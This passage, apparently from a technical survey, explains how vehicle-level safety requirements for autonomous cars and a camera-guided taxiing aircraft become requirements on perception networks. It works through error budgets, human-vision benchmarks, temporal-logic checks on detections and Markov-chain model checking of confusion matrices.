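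The figures describe how researchers write, and they may exaggerate the gap. Li and colleagues note that their search terms probably favoured modelling and verification over perception. Their broad label for abstractions may also have included assumptions about sensors, and authors may omit assumptions for lack of space. Even so, papers often don't state what a perception module must do for a proof to hold.

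Li and colleagues cite a proof that does give the answer. It requires that at most k of every m consecutive measurements are missing. For the braking car, m = 10 and k = 9 would be enough if the distance is right whenever the module detects the obstacle. At least one of the first ten frames from 30 m onwards would then trigger the brakes while the car is still more than 22.5 m away.

The usual methods of the other fields do not check the assumption that a detector never misses ten times in a row. A detection score counts misses regardless of their order, and a robustness proof covers one image at a time. A simulator can refute the assumption by producing such a sequence, but a thousand runs without one do not prove it. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state the detection rates, delays and dropouts their guarantees can tolerate, and show how those guarantees change as perception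 gets worse.

### Networks too large to analyse

Tools that prove properties of neural networks are mostly compared on small networks. The National Academies committee judges that these tools are orders of magnitude short of the scale of current perception models. One standard benchmark uses 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, while the camera image above has more than 2,600 times as many pixels.

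The Dagstuhl participants thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, although they reported successes with the software that makes decisions and plans paths. Zheng and colleagues are more hopeful and argue that current tools can handle realistic networks of the size that control and perception tasks need. Their example, a verified braking system, consists of a learned controller and a model of the vehicle. The two groups may have different networks in mind, since a network that computes a brake command from a few numbers can be far smaller than one that finds pedestrians in a street scene.

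### Separate data, tools and people

The fields also use separate simulators and datasets. A control engineer's simulator may calculate brake pressure precisely without rendering images, while a vision dataset contains real images but no model of the brakes. Competitions are similarly divided. VNN-COMP compares tools that analyse networks by themselves, and a category of ARCH-COMP compares tools that analyse machines controlled by networks. Zheng and colleagues list extending such contests to the interfaces between components as future research.

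Data do not transfer easily even within one industry. At the Swedish workshops, makers of cars and trucks wondered how much images from a car's camera could help to train a truck's perception system, because a truck's camera sits higher. The National Academies committee notes that very few safety-critical applications have a public dataset, and it would like new datasets to state how severe the harm in each scenario could be.

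Commercial interests make it harder to share data and models. The Dagstuhl participants observed that companies treat training data as a competitive advantage, which makes it difficult for others to evaluate the resulting models. If a supplier sells a carmaker a camera with perception software and keeps the network's parameters secret, the carmaker can still record the outputs and count errors. It cannot run tools that prove properties of the network, because those tools need the parameters.

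Few people know both machine learning and safety engineering. Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries in the summer of 2017. None considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight had no knowledge of it. Only ten believed their organisation was well prepared to verify and validate safety-critical machine learning. The sample was small and self-selected, and the numbers have probably improved since. Borg and colleagues also describe incentives that may last longer. Machine learning researchers gain more fame from impressive applications than from better engineering practice, while safety engineers are conservative by profession.

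### A shared description of the scene

Zheng and colleagues propose that all the fields work on a common object, a symbolic world model, which explicitly describes the scene in terms of objects, their properties and the relations between them. For the braking car, it might record a stationary obstacle in the car's own lane, 30 m ahead, give or take 1 m, at a certain moment. The description would also have to include its units and coordinate system, the conditions under which the estimate is reliable, and a way to report "unknown".

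Each field could then work with this description. Vision researchers would build the software that produces it and measure its errors. Control engineers would state requirements and proofs in its terms, because it contains distances rather than pixels. Testers could change its entries to create scenarios, for example by moving the obstacle or replacing it with a cyclist, and measure coverage by the combinations tried. Zheng and colleagues consider this kind of coverage more meaningful than neural coverage, which does not reliably help testers find more faults. A developer who replaces the network would have to show that the new one meets the same guarantees about the description, but might not have to repeat the proof for the whole car.

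The proposal would help most with vocabulary and requirements, but as Zheng and colleagues themselves point out, the description is an output of the perception module. If the module leaves a pedestrian out of the description, the car can hit her even if every later step of reasoning is correct. The same can happen if the module turns a doubtful observation into a definite one. Zheng and colleagues expect that engineers will have to test empirically whether the description matches the world wherever nobody can prove it.

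In the Tempe crash, Uber's system had an explicit description of this kind, but the description was wrong. Because the system recorded its classifications and predictions, investigators could still reconstruct the error second by second. The agenda proposes a direction for research and does not test the full architecture on a vehicle.

### Models without an interface

End-to-end driving models may not expose such a description. The same is true of vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output actions. Many of them build on foundation models, very large networks that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The National Academies committee considers it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to foundation models.

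Without an estimated distance to refer to, an engineer would have to state the requirement in terms of images and commands. For example, the network must brake whenever an image shows a stationary obstacle within 30 m. This brings back the question of which images show such an obstacle. For simple scenes, engineers can use geometry to define them, as the NNLander-VeriF framework does for runways, but a city street is much harder to describe geometrically.

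It also becomes harder to find the cause of a failure. An earlier paper, *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* (Zheng, Mok and colleagues, 2024), discusses a testing method that looks for the places in a program where a rule could be broken. It concludes that the method does not work for a car in which several networks share control of the speed, because nobody can identify those places.

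Tests of the whole vehicle still work, and defenders of end-to-end driving can argue that these are the tests that matter. They can also argue that interfaces between components cause harm. Zheng and colleagues themselves accept that information may be lost at each interface, and information was lost this way in Tempe. An end-to-end network can use cues that a list of objects would leave out, such as a pair of feet visible under a parked van. Its developers can train it to drive well instead of training a detector on a score that weights errors badly. Defenders can also cite the Waymo result on scaling up one family of models.

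These are good reasons to expect that such a car might drive better, but simulation and mileage remain the main evidence of how rarely it crashes. Developers can gain some insight into the network's decisions by training it to list objects alongside its path or to explain its choice in words. But the path need not depend on either output, so a network could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that hits her.

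Zheng and colleagues would let the learned model propose actions while a separate monitor decides whether it may carry them out. When the monitor finds that the conditions for safety no longer hold, a simple controller with a safety proof takes over. For the braking car, the monitor could require a distance of at least v²/12 + 0.25v. It would need a measurement of that distance, so the car would again need a perception module with an explicit output, perhaps one that uses lidar or radar. The Dagstuhl participants also noted that a monitor may restrict the car too much, and that engineers have no settled principle for deciding which to believe when the monitor and the learned component disagree.

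## How does a safety requirement for the vehicle become one for perception?

The people who train the braking car's perception module need a requirement of their own. Nobody can write the seemingly obvious choice, "detect every pedestrian", as a formal property of pixels, and the same is true for obstacles. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, cite earlier work that considers such a specification unrealistic for inputs with so many numbers. They find it simpler to write requirements for the whole system, such as keeping 5 m away from obstacles.

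The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is vague. It could include a person hidden behind a van, a person on a poster, or a person 300 m away who fills four pixels. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, ask whether a classifier should recognise every object within lidar range or every object above a certain size in the image. Until a carmaker and its supplier agree on which objects count, they cannot test whether the supplier has met the requirement.

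Engineers can get round the problem by calculating from the physics how much perception error the car can tolerate, by using human vision as the standard, or by writing rules about the perception module's outputs instead of its input images.

### Error budgets from the physics

Fulton and colleagues argue that correct vision is hard to define in general, but that engineers can start to state requirements once they consider the control task that the vision serves. In the braking example, the controller's threshold is 30 m and the car needs 22.5 m to stop, so the module has to report the obstacle within the 7.5 m between those two distances.

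If a frame falls exactly at 30 m, the module gets the 11 frames counted earlier, one every 0.75 m, and the car hits the obstacle only if the module misses it in all of them.

The number of frames between 30 m and 22.5 m depends on where they fall. If one falls at 30.05 m, the next is at 29.3 m and only ten fall within that range. The requirement should hold wherever the frames fall, so the module may miss at most nine in a row.

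Errors in the estimated distance use up part of the same 7.5 m. If the module overestimates by up to 2 m, it may report an obstacle at 28.5 m as 30.5 m away, and the controller does not brake yet. Braking is certain only when the true distance is 28 m or less. In the sequence that starts at 30 m, the first three frames therefore no longer count, which leaves eight usable frames, from 27.75 m to 22.5 m.

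If the module never misses a frame, how large may the overestimate be? Call the largest overestimate e. The controller is certain to brake at the first frame at or below 30 − e. In the worst case, the frame before it fell just above that distance, so this frame comes almost 0.75 m later. The car is still safe if

30 − e − 0.75 ≥ 22.5

which gives e ≤ 6.75 m, whatever the frame timing. If the module can also miss up to n frames in a row, each miss costs another 0.75 m:

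e + 0.75 × (n + 1) ≤ 7.5

| Largest overestimate e | Longest run of misses n the car tolerates |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 9 |
| 2 m | 6 |
| 4 m | 3 |
| 6 m | 1 |
| 6.75 m | 0 |

These limits don't refer to pixels, and a developer can check them on recordings with known distances. Unlike planner-centric metrics, they give a pass-or-fail result. Perception contracts extend the idea by setting such limits for every state of the system.

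The calculation also determines which pedestrians the perception requirement can cover. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 24 m ahead and stands still, the module gets at least two frames before the 22.5 m point, so it can miss the pedestrian in one of them. If the pedestrian steps out 22 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time even with perfect perception. Preventing that collision requires a different design, such as one in which the car drives more slowly past parked vans.

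These budgets depend heavily on the rest of the car. At 17 m/s (61 km/h) instead of 15 m/s, the car needs 28.3 m to stop. The tolerable run of misses falls from nine to zero, so a single miss can cause a collision if the frames are badly timed. If the network takes 0.1 s to process an image, the car travels another 1.5 m and the budget at 15 m/s shrinks from nine misses to seven. On the wet road, where the car needs 31.9 m, there is no budget at all, and no improvement to the network would help. An engineer who changes the brakes or the controller therefore has to recalculate the perception requirement, even if the network stays the same.

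The budget limits only errors in one direction. A module that reports an obstacle 5 m ahead in every frame would meet it, but would keep the car from reaching its destination. Badithela and colleagues avoid this by specifying both when the car must stop and when it must not. In their example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement where a pedestrian may be standing. It must stop just before that place if a pedestrian is there, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop anywhere earlier.

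The budget also does not give the probability of ten misses in a row, and it assumes a stationary obstacle. For a pedestrian, who may walk, stop or turn round, an engineer first has to decide which movements to allow for.

### Human vision as the yardstick

Physics determines how many frames the module may miss, but not the weather or light in which it should still work. People drive through rain and glare, so their eyesight offers a standard. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change to an image that does not affect people's judgement should not affect the network's output either, and turns this into a requirement that a computer can check.

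They first used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to select eight changes that software can apply to a photograph at any strength: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, noise, compression and two kinds of colour change.

Next, they needed a common scale for the strength of a change, because the same setting can affect two photographs very differently. Brightening may make a car easier to see in a dark image but hide it in a bright one. Their scale uses existing measures of how much worse an image looks to people than the original. It runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that people cannot see the change or that it improves the image.

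About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment. They saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose whether it showed a car. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. For each of the eight changes, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. They sorted the pairs by the strength of the change and used a statistical test to find the strength at which people's answers became significantly worse. A network has to tolerate changes up to that strength.

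Each change leads to two requirements:

- Within the tolerated range, the network must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. For frost, this range ends at 0.84. The check needs the correct label for every image.
- Within a separately measured range, the network must give the same answer for the altered image as for the original, about as often as it does when the change is barely visible. For frost, this range ends at 0.91. The check needs no labels, because it compares the network with itself.

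A program checks a network by drawing many batches of photographs, altering each photograph by a random amount within the range, and estimating how much accuracy or consistency the network loses. The network passes if the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that there is no loss.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested passed, but the test is very strict. A network with no true loss of accuracy would fail it about 95 per cent of the time, because random variation alone would usually make it impossible to rule out a small loss. The sizes of the losses are more informative. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy, while networks for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, lost up to eight points.

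The accuracy and consistency requirements can also rank networks differently. On compressed images, one CIFAR-10 network ranked second of seven on both an existing robustness benchmark and the accuracy requirement, but last on the consistency requirement. A developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed how often its answers changed.

The thresholds apply to new photographs only if they are of the same kind. They barely changed when Hu and colleagues recalculated them from random subsets of the answers, but on CIFAR-10 the accuracy threshold for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A carmaker would therefore need new experiments for its own cameras, and also for pedestrians, because the participants only looked for cars.

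A common objection is that humans and networks fail differently. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that no person notices and still make a network give the wrong answer. Random amounts of frost or blur would almost never produce such an alteration, so a network could pass the test and still be easy to fool. The human limit can also be too lenient. People see poorly on an unlit road, but lidar works in the dark, so a carmaker could reasonably expect more from a car with lidar. A glance of 0.2 seconds is also not much like driving, in which a person watches the scene develop.

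The objection that passing does not make a network safe is correct, but it matters less if the requirement only sets a minimum. When people can still recognise the car in a frosted image, the image contains enough information to recognise it, so missing information cannot explain a network's failure. This holds even if networks and people fail for quite different reasons.

A more serious weakness is that the requirement only compares a network's accuracy on altered images with its accuracy on the originals. In an example by Hu and colleagues, a network that recognises one in three images of each kind satisfies the accuracy requirement. They also left out changes over time, so a network could pass and still miss an obstacle for eleven frames in a row.

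### Rules about a stream of detections

A perception module's outputs are much easier to describe than its inputs. For each frame, the module typically returns a list of objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a box marking its position. Many modules also include a tracker, which gives an object the same identity number from one frame to the next. Engineers can write rules about these lists in a temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time.

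Ordinary temporal logics suit a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance, but the number of objects in view can change from one frame to the next. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced timed quality temporal logic, which can refer to every object in a frame and compare it with objects in later frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended it to spatio-temporal perception logic, which can also express the overlap and size of bounding boxes.

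One of their example formulas concerns pedestrians. Leaving out a final clause about overlapping boxes, and with simpler names for the objects, it is:

□ ∀a@x. ( C(a) = Ped ∧ P(a) > 0.8 ⇒ □ ( τ − x ≤ 1 ⇒ ∃b. ( b = a ∧ C(b) = Ped ∧ P(b) > 0.7 ) ) )

- □ means "always", that is, in this frame and every later one.
- ∀a@x means "for every object a in the frame", and stores the time of that frame as x.
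- C(a) is the object's class and P(a) the module's confidence in that class.
- ⇒ means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".
- τ is the time of the frame under examination, so τ − x ≤ 1 limits the rule to the following second.
- ∃b means "there is an object b", and b = a means that it has the same identity number as a.

Once the module reports a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8, it must report the same object as a pedestrian, with a confidence above 0.7, in every frame for the next second.

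A program can check this rule without knowing whether there really was a pedestrian, because it only compares the module's outputs with each other. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, used this approach to compare two popular detection networks. Rules of this kind can catch:

- an object that changes class
- an object that vanishes in the middle of the image with nothing in front of it
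- a box that jumps from one place to another between frames
- a three-dimensional box that contains no lidar points

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried a rule that an object must get a class within one second and then keep it. They applied it to six frames from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, in which a detector had labelled an object a cyclist, then a pedestrian, then a cyclist again. The detector's output broke the rule, as intended. They mention the Tempe crash as a reason for such rules. By the NTSB's reconstruction, Uber's system would have broken this rule 5.2 seconds before impact, when it changed the pedestrian's class from "vehicle" to "unknown object", provided that it kept the same identity number for her.

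The same method can find mistakes in human labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule about objects that disappear behind others and applied it to KITTI's labels. They found inconsistent labels in 17 of 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program found three frames with inconsistent labels in under two seconds.

The car can also run such checks while driving. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) connected a checking program to the CARLA driving simulator and used scenes that often cause trouble for detectors, such as a cyclist crossing a dark road. With ten objects in view, a check took about 0.6 milliseconds per frame, while a camera running at 20 frames per second leaves 50 milliseconds between frames. The paper does not report how well a broken rule predicts a collision.

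#### What the rules cannot see

A rule that begins "for every object in the frame" is satisfied automatically if the module reports no object. In the braking example, a module that never detects the obstacle therefore satisfies the pedestrian rule. A module that always overestimates the distance by 8 m produces a smooth, plausible stream of estimates, but the car still hits the obstacle. These rules detect inconsistency, which often accompanies errors, so they can miss errors that are consistent.

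They are most useful when a detection flickers early. If the module first reports the obstacle at 60 m, a checking program could use the 40 frames before the car reaches 30 m to notice that the detection comes and goes.

Most of the rules also rely on the tracker. If the tracker gives the pedestrian a new identity number whenever her class changes, the program records one object leaving and another arriving, so the class rule doesn't fail. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects by overlapping boxes rather than by identity number, which makes the formulas more complicated. Some formulas in the full logic take impractically long to check, so their software supports a restricted set.

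It is also unclear where the numbers in a rule should come from. Skysong Innovations, the technology-transfer office of Arizona State University, gives the example that if a cyclist is reported with over 70 per cent confidence, the confidence must not drop below 60 per cent in the next five frames. A looser version in a patent from the university, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position, and the example recording satisfies it. The looser rule may be sensible, because a person on a bicycle looks like a pedestrian, but an engineer who loosens a rule until the data pass learns little about safety.

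Badithela and colleagues object that people have to write such formulas by hand for each scenario and may leave out properties that matter. This objection applies most to rules about particular objects, because a general rule, such as that boxes must not jump across the image, can be used on any recording.

### What each approach needs and misses

| Approach | What it needs | What it misses | Who can use it |
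|---|---|---|---|
| Error budget from physics | A model of the brakes and controller, and true distances to check against | False alarms, and the conditions in which errors occur | A carmaker that knows the whole car; a supplier can then test against the numbers |
| Human yardstick | Experiments with people for each task and kind of image | Runs of misses, and whether an error endangers anyone | Anyone who can run the network on chosen images |
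| Rules about detections | Recorded outputs and usually a reliable tracker | Objects the module never reports, and errors that stay consistent | Carmakers, suppliers and outside testers; also the car itself while driving |

None of the three requires the network's parameters, so a carmaker can use them even if its supplier keeps the network secret.

Each approach can supply what the others lack. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a summary of a research project on such rules, raises the question of how many frames a system may misclassify an object for. An engineer can calculate this kind of limit from the physics of a particular car. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also allow a formula to compare the module's outputs with true labels, so the engineer could write the limit in the logic. If the module may overestimate the distance by up to 2 m, the rule would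 be that in any seven consecutive frames with the obstacle within 28 m, the module reports it at least once at 30 m or less. Human experiments could then help decide how much frost or blur the test recordings should include.

Li and colleagues asked in 2025 for statements about tolerable perception failures, and an error budget is one such statement. With the shared scene description that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2026, budgets and rules could describe objects and distances in the same terms.

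End-to-end driving networks may not output objects that a rule can refer to, but physics still limits how late the braking command can come, because the car must start braking by 22.5 m. Hu and colleagues' consistency requirement could also apply if a tester compares the braking commands for original and altered images.

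## How do test-set errors become a probability of system failure?

An error budget gives the number of consecutive misses the braking car can tolerate. The car's developers also need to know how often the perception module will exceed that number. Computer vision researchers already count a module's errors in a confusion matrix, and control engineers have models of the car. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely an event is in a random process, can combine the matrix with a model of the car to find the probability that the whole car violates its requirement.

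### A confusion matrix as part of a Markov chain

The random process is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each state in the next step. In the braking example, the chain has one state for each of the eleven frames from 30 m to 22.5 m, plus two final states, "brakes in time" and "collision". If the module misses the obstacle in 10 per cent of frames, the car moves from each frame to "brakes in time" with probability 0.9 and to the next frame with probability 0.1, except that a miss in the eleventh frame leads to "collision".

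For every state s, the probability of ending in a collision is an average over the possible next states s′, weighted by how likely each one is:

p(s) = sum over s′ of P(s, s′) × p(s′)

Here p is 1 for "collision" and 0 for "brakes in time". The equation gives 0.1 at the last frame, 0.01 at the frame before, and 10⁻¹¹ at 30 m. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve these equations for chains with up to billions of states and accept requirements written in temporal logic.

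Badithela and colleagues build the chain from a full confusion matrix. They apply this to the car that must stop just before a stretch of pavement only if a pedestrian is there. The road consists of 65 cells. The car's state is its cell and its speed, in cells per step, and the speed can change by at most one per step. The pavement holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this stays the same for the whole run. For a run with a pedestrian, the construction goes as follows:

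1. Take one state of the car, for example cell 1 at speed 10.
2. For each label that the module might return, look up the controller's response. For "pedestrian", the car aims to stop in cell 56, just before the pavement. For "object", it slows to speed 1 and continues. For "nothing", it speeds up to its maximum.
3. Work out which state the car reaches as a result.
4. Look up how often the module returns that label when the truth is a pedestrian, and add this probability to the transition from the old state to the new one.
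5. Repeat this for every state of the car.

In one confusion matrix, the module labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as an object twice and as nothing three times. If two labels lead to the same next state, the probability of reaching that state is the sum of their probabilities. Mistaking a pedestrian for an object is therefore harmless while the car is moving fast, because both labels make it slow down.

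A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which takes it exactly to cell 56, so it has to slow down at each of its ten steps. A classification of either "pedestrian" or "object" is enough at the first nine steps, but the last requires "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. If the car never exceeds speed 1, its stop depends on a single observation, which is right two times out of three. The same confusion matrix can therefore produce a success rate of 9 per cent or 67 per cent, depending on how fast the car drives.

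### Why the highest recall is not always best

Developers of driving software often favour recall over precision, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer pedestrians. Badithela and colleagues varied both and found that higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when no one was there, which breaks another of their requirements.

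We can use their formula for building a matrix from precision and recall to compare two hypothetical modules for the slow car, whose stop depends on one observation.

| | Recall 0.9, precision 0.6 | Recall 0.6, precision 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when a pedestrian is there | 90% | 60% |
| Stops when the pavement is empty | 30% | 3% |
| Correct overall if one approach in 20 has a pedestrian | 71% | 95% |

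The second module looks better overall, but this total counts driving past a pedestrian as no worse than an unnecessary stop. The model checker computes the probability of each, and a carmaker would have to decide how many unnecessary stops to accept to avoid one missed pedestrian.

### Misses that come in runs

The figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the braking car came from raising the miss rate to the eleventh power. That is correct only if a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so the chain needs to account for earlier misses. A simple way to do this is to have each state also record whether the module missed the obstacle in the previous frame.

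The table keeps the overall miss rate at 10 per cent and changes only the probability that one miss is followed by another. The probability of eleven misses in a row is 0.1 times that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Probability of 11 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent frames) | 1.1 frames | 10⁻¹¹ |
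| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 0.035 |
| 1 (errors persist throughout) | the whole approach | 0.1 |

All five modules have the same confusion matrix. If errors were independent between frames, the car would crash once in 100 billion approaches, but if each miss had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, it would crash about once in 29. With independent errors, the car would crash that often only if the module missed the obstacle in about 74 per cent of frames.

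The right fix also depends on why the module misses the obstacle. Doubling the camera's frame rate makes a collision far less likely if the misses are independent, but it doesn't help if they persist because the module cannot recognise this particular obstacle. In that case, the car probably needs another sensor or a better network.

Assuming that errors are independent can make a system look either safer or less safe than it is. In the pedestrian example, the fast car stops correctly only if the module returns a suitable label ten times in a row. If the module settled on one label at the start and kept it, the car would stop correctly in 67 per cent of runs rather than 9 per cent. Persistence helps here because success requires an unbroken run of good observations, but it hurts when failure requires an unbroken run of bad ones.

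Researchers still often assume independence because it is simple. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), for example, sets the probability of detecting a person in one frame equal to the detector's recall and treats frames as independent. According to *The missing link* (2021), the assumption can be reasonable for errors caused by rain or snow, which may disturb each frame independently. It fails when the cause is the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which stays the same in every frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives each tracked object a hidden yes-or-no property that represents whether the detector can currently detect it. This property corresponds to the memory in the table.

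A tracker, which keeps a record of objects across frames, lets the car tolerate more missed detections, but a long enough run of misses can still cause a crash. In a braking case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At the 10 per cent miss rate above, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if frames are independent and 0.025 if each miss has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another.

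Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a driving simulator to test how missed detections affect collisions. They removed the perception module of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and gave the rest of the software the true objects with some left out. A two-state Markov chain determined when an object vanished and for how long. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light. Collisions became less frequent as the detection rate rose to about 75 per cent, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

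Another of their tests imitated the Tempe crash. The module detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame but sometimes identified her as a new object. When this happened in about half the frames, the software could not estimate her speed, did not predict her path and did not brake. Frequent brief errors were dangerous here, though they were fairly harmless when the car was behind another vehicle. Piazzoni and colleagues chose the error patterns by hand, so the tests show which patterns are dangerous but not how often a real module produces them.

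*PEM* (2023) estimates such patterns from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, with a separate chain for each position around the car and level of occlusion. But nuScenes has labels only twice per second. The braking car travels from 30 m to 22.5 m in half a second, so two successive labelled frames would fall at the ends of that stretch, with none in between. Developers need densely labelled sequences to estimate runs of misses, whereas they can compute a confusion matrix from images in any order.

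### Counting what the planner needs

An ordinary confusion matrix also pools objects at all distances, although detectors work better at close range. In *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022) made a separate matrix for each range of distances. At each step, the Markov chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance from the pedestrian. The braking example depends on the matrix for 22.5 m to 30 m.

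Second, they change what the matrix counts. For each image and distance range, they record whether the module reported at least one pedestrian, at least one other obstacle, or both. If five pedestrians are waiting and the module finds one, the car stops, so the four misses do not matter.

They tried this with YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on 85 nuScenes scenes of 20 seconds each. Within 10 m, the detector found only 31 of 158 individual pedestrians. In the count by image, it reported a pedestrian in 22 of the 85 cases where pedestrians were the only objects present. The probability that the car met its requirements was around 20 per cent. At low speeds, using separate matrices by distance instead of one pooled matrix roughly doubled the probability, and counting by what the planner needs raised it further.

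The low figures are weak evidence about detectors in real cars, because the network was trained on a different set of photographs, used one camera and had no tracker. Badithela and colleagues also left out detections that matched no labelled object. Their matrix therefore contains no false alarms for an empty road, and the model cannot be used to estimate how often the car would stop unnecessarily.

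### An aircraft that steers by camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the approach to TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network. They replaced the camera and the network together with a table of probabilities. The size of the table depends only on how many different estimates the network can return, so a much larger network would be no harder to analyse. (Other researchers keep the network in the analysis and replace only the camera, using a model that generates images.)

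They divided the aircraft's possible positions into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and its possible headings into three ranges. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions. For the heading, they gave these probabilities:

| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
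|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position. The Markov chain draws an estimate from the tables, looks up the controller's command (left, straight on or right) and moves the aircraft to its next state. PRISM then computes the probability of either failure within a chosen number of steps.

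They also used the chain to evaluate a safeguard. They derived rules from the network's internal values to recognise images on which it is likely to err. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76 per cent, up from 70 per cent without the check. In the model, the safeguard lowered the probability of both kinds of failure and rarely led to an abort.

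The abort figure also relies on the assumption that failures are independent. In the model, each new image fails the check with probability 0.179 regardless of earlier failures, so three failures in a row have a probability of about 0.6 per cent. If the first image failed because the taxiway was dark, the next will probably fail too, and the real system would abort more often than in the model.

#### How much data, and how fine a grid

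The network never reported "right" when the aircraft was heading left. But even if the 2,101 images were independent, the absence of this error only rules out an error rate above about one in 700 with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for accident-free miles. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a second program, FACT, to turn the image counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. FACT could not analyse more than four steps within two hours, whereas PRISM, using a single number for each probability, analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. The team also left every error that had not occurred in the data out of the interval calculation. Interval models such as that of Peper and colleagues instead give each probability a range, and engineers can check whether the ranges still fit a new environment.

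The grid is also coarse. In the model, one wrong command to turn moves a centred aircraft into the next 3.2 m band, and two further steps without a correction take it off the taxiway. A real aircraft drifts gradually, so the calculated failure probabilities may be too high. A coarse grid can also miss unsafe states. With 5 m cells, a model of the braking car would put 20 m and 25 m in the same cell, although the car can stop from 25 m but not from 20 m. Finer cells reduce this error, but each contains fewer test images.

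### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson and colleagues split the TaxiNet images by lighting and made one table for each group. Heading accuracy was 53.87 per cent on the dark images, against 91.25 per cent on the bright ones, and the errors on the dark images also tended to go in one direction. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network reported this correctly for 499 dark images but reported a leftward heading for 621, which would make the controller steer right. Errors that always push the same way are more dangerous than errors that cancel out, and a plain accuracy figure does not distinguish between them.

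They call a period under one lighting condition a scenario, here 20 steps long. For each scenario, they calculate a summary with two parts:

- A is a table that gives, for each starting state, the probability of being in each safe state at the end.
- b is a list that gives, for each starting state, the probability of failing at some point during the scenario.

Two scenarios in a row have the summary

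(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, with probability b₁, or it can survive, enter the second scenario in some state, as A₁ describes, and fail there.

One of their small examples has two safe states. From state 1, the system stays there with probability 0.6, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.2. From state 2, it moves to state 1 with probability 0.2, stays there with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.1. If the system starts in state 1 and goes through this scenario twice, it fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

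For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues combined two scenarios and assumed that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight, with a probability of at least 0.9. They report the worst case under this assumption.

| Lighting | Probability of failure within 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
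| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled result is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in good light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. Pooling amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next. This is the same kind of independence assumption as in the braking example, and it fails here because darkness causes errors and persists from step to step. The result is worse when darkness comes before light than when it comes after, probably because the aircraft is already off course when it enters the bright stretch.

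The summaries also save time. Computing all of them took about 80 seconds, and combining them takes almost no time. PRISM alone took about 480 seconds to do the calculation for 64 bright scenarios in a row. Engineers can also work backwards from a maximum failure probability to the starting positions that stay within it, which could become a rule for when the aircraft may start taxiing on its own.

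#### When nobody knows the order in advance

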